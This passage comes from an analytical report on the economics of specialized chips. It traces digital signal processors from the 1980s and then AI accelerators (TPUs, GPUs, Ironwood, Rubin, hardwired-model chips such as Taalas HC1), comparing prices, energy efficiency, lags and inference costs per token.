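Hays also compares DSPs with a simple general processor by counting the instructions needed for each coefficient of a filter:

| Feature added | Instructions per coefficient |
|---|---|
| None (simple general processor) | 9 |
| Multiply and add in one instruction | 7 |
| Memory pointers that advance automatically | 5 |
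| Storage that wraps around, so new samples replace old ones | 4 |
| Loop counting that needs no extra instructions | 3 |
| Loading and arithmetic in parallel | 1 |

At the same clock speed, the DSP was almost ten times as fast, which in 1980 determined whether most applications could run. As in the video encoder experiment, no single change accounts for most of the gain.

Comparing chips on the same process node gives DSPs a somewhat larger advantage in energy. According to data in *Assessing Trends in Performance per Watt for Signal Processing Applications* (2015), among 130 nm chips, a Texas Instruments DSP from 2003 did 14 times as many multiply-adds per joule as a PowerPC processor and 39 times as many as a Pentium 4. But at 40 nm, an Nvidia gaming GPU from 2010 was slightly more efficient than a Texas Instruments DSP from 2013. DSPs' advantage over general-purpose processors came from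 having many multipliers and a steady supply of data, which GPUs also had.

The lag is harder to establish. The foreword to Texas Instruments' *TMS32010 User's Guide* (1983) says researchers had promoted digital signal processing since the late 1950s, and that speech researchers and geophysical prospectors already used it on general-purpose computers. The Computer History Museum dates some of the first standard multiplier chips to 1970. By the late 1970s, video and defence customers were buying larger ones. The first single-chip processors came about 20 years after the laboratory work, 10 years after the first multiplier chips and perhaps 2 or 3 years after the larger ones. The 10-year figure is probably the most useful, because by 1970 manufacturers saw a market for chips that sped up this arithmetic.

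### Prices after launch

The TMS32010 ran 5 million instructions per second (MIPS). IEEE Spectrum's *TMS32010 Digital Signal Processor* gives its price as $500 and its first-year sales as about 1,000 units. Wages, a Texas Instruments marketing manager, puts the price at around $1,000 in a 1995 article, *Lower DSP bucks = More system bang*, and says only researchers and the military could afford it. Frantz's *Digital Signal Processor Trends* (2000) lists $150 for a typical DSP of 1982.

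| Texas Instruments chip | Year | Price | Quantity ordered | MIPS | Price per MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMS32010 | 1983 | $500 | – | 5 | $100 |
| TMS320C1x | 1991 | Under $5 | 1 | About 5 | Under $1 |
| TMS320C203 | 1995 | $4.95 | 250,000 | 40 | $0.12 |
| TMS320C6201 | About 1999 | $96 | 10,000 | 1,600 | $0.06 |

The 1995 price comes from Texas Instruments' press release *New TI DSP Generation* (1995), and the 1999 price from a slide titled *TMS320C62x Fixed-Point Processors*. The first two rows are the best comparison because their performance is about the same. Between them, the price fell roughly 100-fold in eight years, or by a factor of 1.8 a year. With the other launch prices, the annual factor is between 1.5 and 1.9.

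Counting instructions exaggerates the later progress because the C6201's instructions were simpler than the TMS32010's. The TMS32010 needed two instructions for a multiply-and-add, while the C6201, which ran eight instructions at once, used four instruction slots per multiply-and-add. Measured in multiply-and-adds, the price fell about 830-fold from 1983 to 1999, or by a factor of 1.5 a year.

Specialized chips alone didn't bring wide use. Talking dolls and hearing aids used DSPs by 1988, but the large markets in phones, modems and disk drives developed mainly in the 1990s, about a decade after the first chips, when a chip cost a few dollars. Speak & Spell reached consumers immediately because its chip did one undemanding job.

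Frantz expected prices to fall much faster. In late 2000, he reported a company projection that a 5,000-MIPS chip would cost $1.50 by 2002, or 0.03 cents per MIPS. The C6201 had cost 6 cents per MIPS about three years before that date, so the projection implied a 200-fold drop in the price per MIPS. Hays, writing in 2004, still described this family of chips as suited to products that weren't sensitive to price or power.

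### Frantz's law of power

Gene Frantz observed that the power a DSP needs per MIPS halves every 18 months, and named the trend Gene's law after himself. One milliwatt per MIPS equals one nanojoule per instruction, so the law also describes energy per instruction. It implies that energy efficiency improves by a factor of 1.59 a year, or about 100 in a decade.

| Period | Energy at the start | Energy at the end | Actual gain | Gain under Gene's law |
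|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–1992 | 150 nanojoules per instruction | 12.5 | 12 times | About 100 times |
| 2003–2013 | 4.3 nanojoules per multiply-and-add | 1.2 | 3.5 times | About 100 times |

The first row uses Frantz's figures. Another table in his article starts from 250 nanojoules in 1980, which gives only a 20-fold gain by 1990. The 1990 figure of 12.5 nanojoules looks sound, since a Texas Instruments data sheet for a chip of that generation implies 11.75. The trend in Frantz's article reaches a 100-fold gain per decade only after 1992. Its endpoint of 0.1 nanojoules, dated 2000 in one table and 2002 in another, was at least partly a projection.

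The second row compares Texas Instruments chips in *Assessing Trends in Performance per Watt for Signal Processing Applications*. The comparison may understate progress, because the company designed its chips for different uses. The most efficient chip in the data, from 2009, was 5.8 times as efficient as the 2003 chip. Energy efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year in the 1980s and by 1.1 to 1.35 a year after 2003, which is close to the recent rate for bitcoin miners.

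Much of the improvement had come from lowering voltage, and there was little room left to lower it further. A circuit's switching energy is roughly proportional to the square of its voltage, so going from 5 to 3.3 volts should cut it by a factor of (5/3.3)², or 2.3. Texas Instruments' data sheet gives exactly that figure for its 3.3-volt chips. Frantz's article projected a drop from 1.5 volts in 2000 to 0.2 volts about a decade later, which would have cut switching energy by another factor of 56. Manufacturers never got close to 0.2 volts, because transistors leak too much current at such low voltages.

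### Why some algorithms waited decades

Frantz's figures for a typical DSP rise from 50,000 transistors in 1982 to 500,000 in 1992. At that rate, an algorithm that needs *n* transistors becomes affordable in roughly the year:

1982 + 10 × log₁₀(*n* / 50,000)

A hypothetical algorithm that needs a million transistors would become practical to run in 1995. The delay would be 33 years if a mathematician published it in 1962 but only two years if it were published in 1993, even though the engineers' skill and the algorithm's value are the same in both cases.

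The best-known algorithms in the field broadly fit this pattern:

| Algorithm | Published | Early chip or mass-market use | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed–Solomon codes | 1960 | Compact disc players, 1982 | 22 |
| Low-density parity-check codes | 1962 | Satellite television standard DVB-S2, 2005 | 43 |
| Fast Fourier transform | 1965 | Single-chip DSPs, about 1980 | 15 |
| Turbo codes | 1993 | Third-generation phones, 2001 | 8 |

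The fast Fourier transform separates a signal into its frequencies. For 1,024 samples, it reduces the work from about a million steps to about ten thousand. Researchers used it on large computers almost at once, so the 15 years are the wait for a cheap chip that could run it. The three codes add redundant data so that a receiver can correct errors. A compact disc player has to check 7,350 blocks of data a second to keep the music playing even when the disc is scratched.

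Transistors were only one cause of delay. Reed–Solomon codes also needed a fast decoding method, which mathematicians found in the late 1960s. Most researchers forgot about low-density parity-check codes until the 1990s, when they learned from turbo codes that a decoder could get excellent results by going over the same data several times. Much of the eight-year interval for turbo codes was a wait for a phone standard and new networks. These intervals start at publication because it is unclear when each algorithm first proved its commercial value.

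A costly human-level AI system would resemble turbo codes more than the older algorithms. It would run on existing chips, so engineers could start making it cheaper immediately.

### Programmable chips against fixed circuits

Fixed circuits were much more efficient than early DSPs. Hays gives the example of a method for compressing telephone speech. A first-generation DSP could handle one call, while a custom chip made with the same technology could handle eight. The DSP used much of its area and power for instruction overhead.

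Companies often chose programmable chips anyway, because a fixed chip has to be redesigned for each new application or standard. Suppose a fixed chip costs $2 to make, and enough DSPs to do the same work cost $16. If designing the fixed chip costs $2 million, it pays off only after about 143,000 units. If manufacturing costs then fall tenfold but the design cost doesn't change, the saving per unit falls from $14 to $1.40. The break-even volume rises to about 1.4 million units, and a new standard can arrive before the company sells that many.

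Modems and phones changed quickly enough for programmability to matter. In 1997, two formats for 56-kilobit modems were competing, and Texas Instruments' DSPs ran one of them, U.S. Robotics' x2. A common standard followed in 1998, and many owners could switch to it by updating their software. Speak & Spell could use a fixed speech chip because one company controlled both the recordings and the player, so no outside standard could make the chip obsolete.

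The real-time deadline also favoured programmable chips. Once a DSP can keep up with a call, a fixed-function chip that is eight times as fast doesn't make the call any better. The faster chip can still be the better choice where battery life matters or where one machine handles many calls, as in a telephone exchange. An AI data centre is like the exchange, since it can always use extra capacity to serve other customers.

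### Absorption into larger chips

Early DSPs saved time and memory by packing complex operations into short instructions. By the mid-1990s, Texas Instruments' 16-bit line had more than 130 such instructions. Hays argues that their complexity made it hard to raise the clock speed or to write good compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. One such chip ran at 160 MHz when a simpler general-purpose processor made with a slightly older manufacturing process exceeded 600 MHz. In 1997, the company introduced a new design with simple instructions that ran in parallel.

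Meanwhile, general processors were gaining multiply-and-add instructions and the other features Hays listed. He estimated that a single combined processor at 200 MHz could run a third-generation phone's main tasks, including 38 MHz for speech compression and 62 MHz for video encoding. Using one processor avoided the overhead and power use of moving data between two.

Even where the DSP remained a distinct circuit, manufacturers stopped putting it in its own package. Frantz's article shows a phone chip that combines a DSP with a controller, fixed logic, memory and analog circuits. In disk drives, Seagate used a Texas Instruments chip with a built-in DSP to replace five separate parts in 1996. Buyers then paid for the whole chip, so its price no longer shows how quickly the signal processing inside it got cheaper.

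## Case history: AI accelerators

A neural network spends most of its time multiplying and adding numbers, as a digital signal processor does. Researchers first ran large networks on GPUs, which already had many multipliers working in parallel, so AI started from a much better general chip than bitcoin mining or video encoding did. GPU makers then added circuits for neural networks. These circuits therefore provided part of the one-time gain from specialized hardware without a move to a new kind of chip.

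### Dates and lags

In 2012, AlexNet, a neural network that ran on two GPUs, won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Google had been discussing special chips since 2006, but its data centres had so much idle capacity that the few suitable programs could run there almost for free, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017). In 2013, the company projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres. It then designed, built and installed the first TPU in 15 months.

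| Starting point | Specialized hardware | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | Google's first TPU in service, 2015 | 3 years |
| Google's projection, 2013 | Google's first TPU in service, 2015 | about 2 years |
| AlexNet, 2012 | First Nvidia GPU with matrix units, 2017 | 5 years |
| Transformer published, 2017 | Nvidia GPUs with transformer units, 2022 | 5 years |
| ChatGPT released, late 2022 | Chips aimed at generating tokens, 2025–2026 | 3 to 4 years |

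The 2013 projection is the closest thing here to a proof of commercial value, and its two-year lag is similar to bitcoin's. The transformer is the network design behind current language models. Its five-year lag starts at publication, when few people expected it to become a mass-market product. Nvidia announced its transformer units, which switch parts of a model between 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, months before ChatGPT came out, so the lag measured from ChatGPT's release is slightly negative.

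The last row covers several kinds of chip. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) dates Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, to November 2025. The eighth generation has separate chips for training (8t) and inference (8i), according to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, which generates tokens very quickly for one user at a time, entered full production in August 2026 (Wheatley, *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*, 2026). Cerebras, which makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, introduced its first in 2019, before there was much demand for generated text.

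Engineering accounts for only part of the lag between ChatGPT's release and the tape-out of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out, while OpenAI's figure of nine months covers only the design. Work began in mid-2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release.

### The first TPU

The first TPU was a simple chip. Its grid of multipliers took up about a quarter of its area and its main data buffer almost a third, while control circuits needed only 2%. It had about a dozen instructions, which the host server sent to it. The multipliers worked on 8-bit integers, which can take a sixth of the energy and area of 16-bit floating-point multiplication. At 700 million cycles a second, the grid's peak speed was:

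256 × 256 multipliers × 2 operations × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations per second

Jouppi and colleagues tested six networks that represented 95% of the inference work in Google's data centres. Simple layered networks made up 61% of the work, networks that process sequences such as speech and text made up 29%, and image networks like AlexNet made up 5%. The comparison machines were an Intel Haswell processor and an Nvidia K80 GPU, which Google had in the same data centres.

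| TPU compared with | Speed per chip | Work per watt, whole server | Work per watt, without the host processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haswell CPU, 22 nm | 15 to 29 times | 17 to 34 times | 41 to 83 times |
| K80 GPU, 28 nm | 13 to 15 times | 14 to 16 times | 25 to 29 times |

The lower number in each range is an average that weights the six networks equally, and the higher one is an average weighted by use. Google kept its costs confidential and offered work per watt as a substitute. The TPU and the K80 were both 28 nm chips, so the K80 row is close to a fair comparison, and it shows a one-time gain of roughly 15-fold. One program ran no faster on the TPU than on the GPU, while another ran 60 times faster.

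Response-time limits explain part of the TPU's lead over the K80. For one program, developers wanted 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. The K80 could process a batch of 16 requests in 6.7 milliseconds or 64 in 8.3, so it had to use the smaller batch, which cut its throughput by 63%. The TPU did about 17 times as much work as the K80 under that limit. With a limit of 8.3 milliseconds, its lead would have been only six- to eightfold.

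The K80 was also a slightly weak baseline. Google ruled out Nvidia's newer Maxwell GPU because its memory lacked the required error protection, and ran the K80 below its top clock speed to reduce power use and cooling.

The TPU could also have been much faster. Four of the six programs spent much of their time waiting for weights from memory, which delivered only 34 gigabytes a second, compared with 160 for each K80 chip. In a simulation, giving the TPU the K80's type of memory made it about two to three times as fast, while raising its clock speed by 50% made almost no difference.

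### Why generating text depends on memory

A language model first processes the prompt, and can handle all its tokens in parallel because they are already available. It then generates the answer one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. The accelerator must fetch the model's weights again for each new token, but one fetch can serve a whole batch of users.

The chip also keeps a key-value cache for each user, which holds intermediate results for all the earlier text, and it has to reread that cache at every step. Users generally can't share these caches. If memory traffic is the only limit, then:

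tokens per second per user = *B* / (*W* + *nK*)

cost per token = (*C* / *B*) × (*W* / *n* + *K*)

Here *B* is memory bandwidth, *W* the size of the weights, *K* the size of one user's cache, *n* the number of users and *C* the cost of the hardware per second. Adding users lowers the cost per user because they share the reading of the weights, but it slows each user down because the chip reads more caches at each step.

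Take Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. Patel and Singh give 140 gigabytes for its weights and 1.3 gigabytes for the cache of a user with about 4,000 tokens of text. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs can read 64,000 gigabytes a second. Suppose each GPU costs $1.84 an hour, which is what Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, estimate for an operator that owns the closely related GB200:

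| Users at once | Tokens per second per user | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 453 | 453 | $9.03 |
| 10 | 418 | 4,183 | $0.98 |
| 100 | 237 | 23,704 | $0.17 |
| 500 | 81 | 40,506 | $0.10 |

Going from one user to ten slows each user by only 8% and cuts the cost by a factor of nine. Going from 100 users to 500 slows each one by a factor of 2.9 and cuts the cost by only 41%. Plotting the second column against the fourth gives the curve of speed against cost, and an operator can choose any point on it without changing the chips or the model.

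Long conversations cost more to serve because the cache grows with the text, reaching 42.9 gigabytes per user at 128,000 tokens. At that length, ten users get 112 tokens a second each at $3.64 per million tokens, and adding users can't bring the cost below $2.74, compared with a floor of $0.08 for short conversations. Model designers have therefore worked hard to shrink the cache. At 4,000 tokens, GPT-3's cache took 19.3 gigabytes, about 15 times as much as Llama 3 70B's.

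Real systems fall well short of these figures at high speed. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives the example of GLM-5, a model that uses only a small part of its weights for each token. An eight-GPU B200 server could in theory generate 3,047 tokens a second for one user, but the best result with conventional software was 256. A GPU normally runs a model as thousands of small programs in succession, and starting each one takes time. The delay before memory responds also hasn't improved across GPU generations, although bandwidth has. In one measured configuration, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's total output from 5,900 tokens a second to 200.

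Software can also lower the cost of inference. In speculative decoding, the system predicts several tokens ahead and the model checks them all in one pass, so one fetch of the weights can yield several tokens. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that a version of this method cut the cost of running DeepSeek R1 in one configuration from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens.

### Where the later gains came from

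Since the first TPU, AI chips have improved through number formats with fewer bits, better matrix circuits, faster memory and better transistors. The first three depend largely on design, so anyone comparing two chips can easily overestimate how much of the improvement came from the process node.

Halving the number of bits in each weight halves the memory traffic for weights. Patel and colleagues compared Nvidia's Hopper GPUs from 2022 with the later Blackwell generation on DeepSeek R1. At best, Blackwell produced 65 times as much output per GPU when both used 8-bit numbers, and 100 times as much when Blackwell used 4-bit numbers, so the narrower format added a factor of about 1.5. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, can store weights in 3.125 bits, which would cut storage for a model with 2.8 trillion weights from about 1,490 gigabytes to 1,094. Each reduction in bits risks some accuracy,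 and few bits are left to remove.

Nvidia's V100 of 2017 introduced matrix units, circuits that multiply small matrices with one instruction, which removed much of the overhead that the TPU had avoided. Rubin's matrix units do twice as much 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic as Blackwell's. More arithmetic helps with reading prompts and serving large batches, but it does little when a chip is waiting for weights to load from memory. Jouppi and colleagues had already found in simulations that quadrupling the number of multipliers made the first TPU slightly slower on average.

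GPU memory bandwidth has risen two- to threefold per generation. Links between chips also matter, because a large model has to be spread over many chips. Nvidia's NVL72 systems connect 72 GPUs through a network that gives each one roughly ten times the bandwidth of ordinary data-centre links. At 60 tokens a second per user, each GPU in an NVL72 produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in an eight-GPU server. At 130 tokens a second per user, the advantage disappeared because the batches were small enough for eight GPUs to handle.

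**Better transistors.** *Defying Moore*, a study in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates what smaller transistors alone contribute. It divides a model's running time into parts limited by bandwidth, arithmetic and delays. Going from 12 nm to 3 nm makes the arithmetic up to 14.5 times as fast, because a chip of the same size fits 6.7 times as much circuitry and runs at 2.2 times the clock speed. Bandwidth stays the same, since designers can attach fast memory to chips on older nodes as well. If bandwidth takes 26% of the time, arithmetic 64% and delays 10%, then:

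speedup = 1 / (0.26 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

The study's upper estimate for language models is a 2.9-fold gain from 12 nm to 3 nm, compared with the eightfold gain that people would traditionally expect from three new nodes. From 7 nm to 3 nm, the gain is at most 1.45-fold. Over the eight years from the 12 nm V100 to the first 3 nm AI chips in late 2025, a 2.9-fold gain averages about 14% a year.

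The result depends on the mix of work. The same formula gives a sixfold speedup for a mix of 90% arithmetic and 10% bandwidth. It gives almost no speedup for generating text in small batches, which is almost entirely limited by bandwidth. The study's mix comes from BERT, an older model that reads text rather than writing it. The speedup figure also doesn't account for energy use. According to the study's scaling figures, a 3 nm circuit uses 57% less power than the same one at 12 nm, which matters to an operator that is short of electricity.

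The move from Hopper to Blackwell supports the study's main point. Both chips use versions of the same 5 nm-class process, so better transistors can explain very little of the difference between them. Although Blackwell costs more, Patel and colleagues found that it produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as Hopper at 40 tokens a second per user, and 65 times as many at 116.

### Measured costs in 2026

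These comparisons come from InferenceX, an open benchmark that SemiAnalysis updates continuously. It runs the same models on chips from several makers, records speed and throughput, and divides an estimated hourly cost by the output. The costs below exclude idle time and the service provider's margin. The September rows come from *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026). The autumn rows come from *Agentic inference costs* and the summer rows from *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, both by SemiAnalysis. In the tests marked 8K/1K, the model reads about 8,000 tokens and writes about 1,000.

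| Model and test | Chip | Tokens per second per user | Cost per million tokens | Number format and software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B, 8K/1K | Google Ironwood | 100 | $0.181 | 8-bit, vLLM with TorchTPU preview, September |
| Qwen3.5 397B, 8K/1K | Nvidia B200 | 100 | $0.222 | 8-bit, September |
| Qwen3.5 397B, 8K/1K | Nvidia B200 | 100 | $0.044 | 4-bit, SGLang, autumn |
| Qwen3.5 397B, 8K/1K | Nvidia B300 | 200 | $0.119 | 4-bit, SGLang, summer |
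| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 8K/1K | Nvidia B300 | 200 | $1.41 | 4-bit, SGLang, summer |
| GLM-5.2/5.3, coding agents | Nvidia B200 | 100 | $0.029 | 4-bit, Dynamo with SGLang, autumn |

In the second and third rows, the same GPU runs the same model at the same speed, but one run costs a fifth as much as the other. The cheaper run used 4-bit numbers and newer software, and probably speculative decoding, which the September test left out. The difference between Ironwood's $0.181 and the B200's $0.044 therefore comes mostly from number formats and software.

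The agent test looks cheap for a different reason. It replays real coding sessions with a median input of 140,000 tokens, and the system has already processed and cached up to 99% of a typical input. Its cost per million tokens is therefore a poor guide to the cost of writing a million new ones.

Software improves fastest on new chips and new models. The B200's cost in the GLM row fell 53% in one to two months, but Patel and colleagues saw no change over four months on one well-established setup with Nvidia's H200, a late Hopper GPU, because its software was already close to the hardware's limit. Early tests of a new chip therefore tend to understate its eventual performance, and comparing a new chip with an old result for its predecessor overstates the gain from the hardware.

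Rubin gives the clearest view of a single hardware step. Ibarra and colleagues used measurements that the cloud company CoreWeave had made on a pre-production system running DeepSeek R1, and set them against their own July 2026 results for GB200. Rubin was about 1.5 times cheaper per output token at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user, and 3 times cheaper at 200 to 250. Memory accounts for most of the lower figure. Rubin has 2.8 times the bandwidth of Blackwell and costs $3.57 per GPU-hour instead of $1.84:

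2.8 / (3.57 / 1.84) ≈ 1.4

### Makers' claims

Chip makers usually quote results at the token speed where their chip has the largest lead. Bacudo (2026), in *NVIDIA touts GB300 to slash AI agent inference costs*, reports Nvidia's claim that GB300, the later version of Blackwell, cuts the cost per token by up to 35 times compared with Hopper in low-latency use. The claim is consistent with the range Patel and colleagues measured, but a customer who is content with 40 tokens a second gets less than a third of that gain.

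CoreWeave advertised that Rubin produces ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell. Ibarra and colleagues point out that this figure applies at about 150 tokens a second per user and compares Rubin with GB200 results from 2025. Compared with GB300 on July 2026 software, Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt at up to 100 tokens a second and four times as many at around 200.

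In August, Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* went further and claimed up to 35 times lower token costs than GB300 for coding agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Nvidia made the measurement itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed it. Some of the gain may be real, because large models and long sessions benefit most from Rubin's bigger and faster memory. But a chip maker can make such a ratio as large as it likes by comparing the chips near the older one's top speed, where the older chip's output drops towards zero. In the summer results for that model and the same kind of agent work, GB300 could not reach 200 tokens a second per user. At 300 tokens a second on DeepSeek R1, Rubin had a fivefold cost advantage over GB300, mainly because GB300 could barely run at that speed.

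OpenAI's claims for Jalapeño are more modest. Besides the gain of up to 1.9 times in work per watt, Free Press Journal's *'We Made A Chip And It Is Fast'* reports up to 3.6 times lower latency across three open models. Shan and colleagues, whom OpenAI invited to test the chip, found that on several open models it beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test.

### How much of the move AI has already made

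Comparisons between current ASICs and GPUs give a rough estimate of how much specialized chips lower inference costs. In the September test, at 20 tokens a second per user, Google's Ironwood produced 5% more tokens per chip than Nvidia's B200 but 50% more per dollar. Almost all of the saving per token came from Ironwood's lower hourly cost. Patel and colleagues put Nvidia's gross margin at about 75%, so customers pay roughly four times what the hardware costs to make. Much of Ironwood's advantage therefore probably comes from a smaller margin rather than better circuits. At most speeds per user, it produced fewer tokens per chip than Nvidia's GPUs.

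Results from November support the same conclusion. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) found that Ironwood gave 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as three GPUs from Nvidia and AMD when running GLM-5.2 with 8-bit numbers for coding agents. Nvidia's GPUs were still cheaper with 4-bit numbers, which reduce quality somewhat and which Ironwood has no circuits for.

The first TPU did about 15 times as much work as a GPU on the same process node. The best current ASICs for language models in general lead GPUs by a factor of about 2 or less per watt or per chip, so GPUs have made up a factor of 7 or 8 of the original 15. A current AI GPU has much of what made the first TPU efficient, including large matrix units and circuits for low-precision numbers. Patel and Singh cite an estimate that GPUs still bring in about 80% of revenue from AI accelerators, but that share understates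 how specialized the hardware has become.

The largest remaining gain from this kind of specialization is in speed for a single user. Cerebras' chip holds 44 gigabytes of memory next to its arithmetic circuits and can read it at 21,000 terabytes a second, about 330 times the bandwidth of the eight-GPU server. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达宣布Groq 3 LPX全面投产* (2026), a Chinese news report, Groq 3 LPX generates 3,400 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model. The drawback is limited memory capacity, since a 2.8-trillion-weight model in 4-bit form would fill about 34 Cerebras wafers before storing any user's cache. Nvidia presents its Groq chip as an addition to its GPUs, which still process the prompts.

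GPU software is competing for this market too. TileRT, which runs a whole model as one continuous program, reached 494 tokens a second per user on GLM-5 with ordinary B200s, though it can serve only one request at a time. SemiAnalysis argues that many operators will prefer such software to special chips, because they can return the same GPUs to ordinary work when demand for fast answers falls. But engineers have to redo much of the work for each new model design, which is also one of the ASIC's main weaknesses.

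A larger hardware gain would require giving up more flexibility than any of these chips does, for example by fixing one model's weights in the circuits. Without that step, the first costly human-level system would start on hardware that already has most of the one-time gain. Its operator could expect perhaps another factor of two from a better ASIC, and somewhat more from paying a smaller margin.

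## Designs that wire a single model into the chip

The accelerators in the previous section can run many different models because they read the weights from memory. A chip that runs only one model can do without most of that memory. Its weights stop changing once training ends, so a designer can build them into the circuit. Such a chip is the closest counterpart in AI to a bitcoin miner, which has the SHA-256 calculation built into its circuit.

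### Turning weights into circuits

A general multiplier has to handle any pair of numbers. If one of them is a weight that never changes, most of the multiplier is unnecessary, and a weight of zero needs no circuit. Multiplying by 7 takes one subtraction, because 7*x* = 8*x* − *x* and multiplying by 8 only shifts the binary digits, which needs wires but no logic. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) gives the example of a weight of 0.375, which needs one adder of 16 logic gates instead of a general multiplier of about 250.

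The larger saving comes from avoiding memory traffic. Li calculates that fetching the 14 gigabytes of weights in a 7-billion-weight model takes about 2.24 joules per token, and a hardwired chip never fetches them. But batching already spreads that energy over many users, and each user's key-value cache still needs ordinary memory. In the earlier example of Llama 3 70B, the weights make up 99% of the memory traffic with one user and only 18% with 500. Hardwiring therefore helps most when an operator wants very fast answers for a few users at a time.

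Wiring a model into the chip also helps less in long sessions, because the cache grows with each token. *From LLM to Silicon* (Ganti and Xu, 2026) puts the cache of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, at 128 kilobytes per token. A 2,000-token conversation needs about 256 megabytes, which can fit on a chip. A coding agent with 140,000 tokens of input would need about 18 gigabytes, more than the model's weights in 16-bit form.

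### The one manufactured chip

Taalas, a Toronto start-up founded in 2023, announced the HC1 in February 2026. The chip runs only Llama 3.1 8B and generates about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. Taalas lists its area as 815 square millimetres, with 53 billion transistors made on a 6 nm process.

Taalas's chip stores the weights in read-only memory and the caches in a smaller amount of rewritable memory. The company's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, claims in The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) that a single transistor can store a four-bit weight and multiply by it, but Taalas hasn't explained how. A card with one chip uses about 200 watts.

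Published speed ratios depend on which GPU the HC1 is compared with. ITdaily's *28 times faster than Nvidia B200* gives 594 tokens a second for Nvidia's B200. CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026) repeats Taalas' claim that the HC1 is 73 times as fast as the older H200, which implies about 230 tokens a second for the H200.

None of these is a cost ratio, because a GPU is least efficient when it serves one user. In a forum discussion of the chip that includes dust42's cost estimate, another commenter cites an Nvidia result in which an H200 running a somewhat larger Llama model for many users produced 12,000 tokens a second in total. If the HC1 handles one request at a time, its total output is only about 1.4 times the H200's.

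Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* puts the chip's cost at $0.0075 per million tokens, or 46 cents an hour per card. A GPU that produced 12,000 tokens a second at $1.84 an hour, the previous section's figure for the newer GB200, would cost $0.043 per million. On this rough comparison, the HC1 is about six times cheaper. This probably overstates its advantage, because the GPU's speed comes from a test with a larger model on an older chip.

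The HC1 and the GPU also run slightly different versions of the model. Bajic writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the HC1 stores its weights in a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, which makes its answers somewhat worse than a GPU's. The next generation of the chip will use a standard 4-bit format.

There is little independent evidence for Taalas's claims. Taalas measured both its own chip and the B200, and The Next Platform was still waiting for outside tests at launch. Willison found the public demonstration so fast that a video "would look more like a screenshot". That supports the claim about speed for one user, but the demonstration doesn't measure power use or cost.

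### Designs on paper

The other designs have impressive numbers too, but nobody measured them on a finished chip.

| Design | Model | Main result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC1, 6 nm | Llama 3.1 8B | 17,000 tokens a second for one user | Taalas' test of a working chip |
| Hardwired-Neuron unit, 5 nm | GPT-oss 120B | 249,960 tokens a second in total | Circuit layout and simulation |
| Immutable Tensor Architecture, 28 nm | Llama 2 7B | Multiply units 4.85 times smaller | Gate-count model |
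| Ganti and Xu's design, 3 nm | Llama 3.1 8B | 29,809 tokens a second | Formulas in a design program |

The most detailed design is by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*. They wanted to hardwire GPT-oss 120B, OpenAI's open model with about 120 billion 4-bit weights. A separate fixed multiplier for every weight would take 176,000 square millimetres of silicon. The circuit pattern would differ across that whole area, so the factory would need more than 200 sets of masks, costing over $6 billion.

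Their way around this relies on the fact that a 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values. Each output of a layer is a sum of 2,880 inputs, each multiplied by its weight. Inputs that share the weight *a* can be added first:

*ax*₁ + *ax*₂ + *ax*₃ = *a*(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃)

The circuit then needs 16 multiplications instead of 2,880. A model's weights determine only the wiring that connects each input to its group. Liu and colleagues put this wiring in the upper metal layers, so their 16 chips can share 60 of about 70 masks, including all the most expensive ones. Sharing cuts the cost of the masks from $480 million to $65 million. Together, the shared masks and a circuit 15 times as dense give the 112-fold reduction they report, though the baseline is a design no company would have paid for.

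The performance claims need more caution because the H100 used for comparison ran very slowly. The simulated system produces 5,555 times as many tokens a second as the H100 and 1,047 times as many per joule. But it works on up to 216 sequences at once, producing about 1,160 tokens a second for each, while the H100 produced only 45 in total. An H100 could produce 56 tokens a second even if it reread all 60 gigabytes of weights for every token, and this model uses only 4 of its 128 experts (separate blocks of weights) for each token. If batching raised the H100 to 4,500 tokens a second at the same power, the hardwired system's lead would shrink to 56-fold in speed, or 3.5-fold per chip, and about tenfold in energy.

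Liu and colleagues' cost estimate has the same weakness. They calculate that one rack of eight systems, with new weights every year, does 8.6 times as much work per dollar as a cluster of H100s. If each H100 produced about 390 tokens a second instead of 45, the advantage would disappear. A larger production run would restore some of the advantage, because design and manufacturing preparation make up nearly all of the rack's cost.

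In their layout, the circuits that hold the hardwired weights take up 69% of each chip but use only 25% of its power, so making them more efficient would save little more power. Caches, links between chips and the remaining arithmetic use the other 75%.

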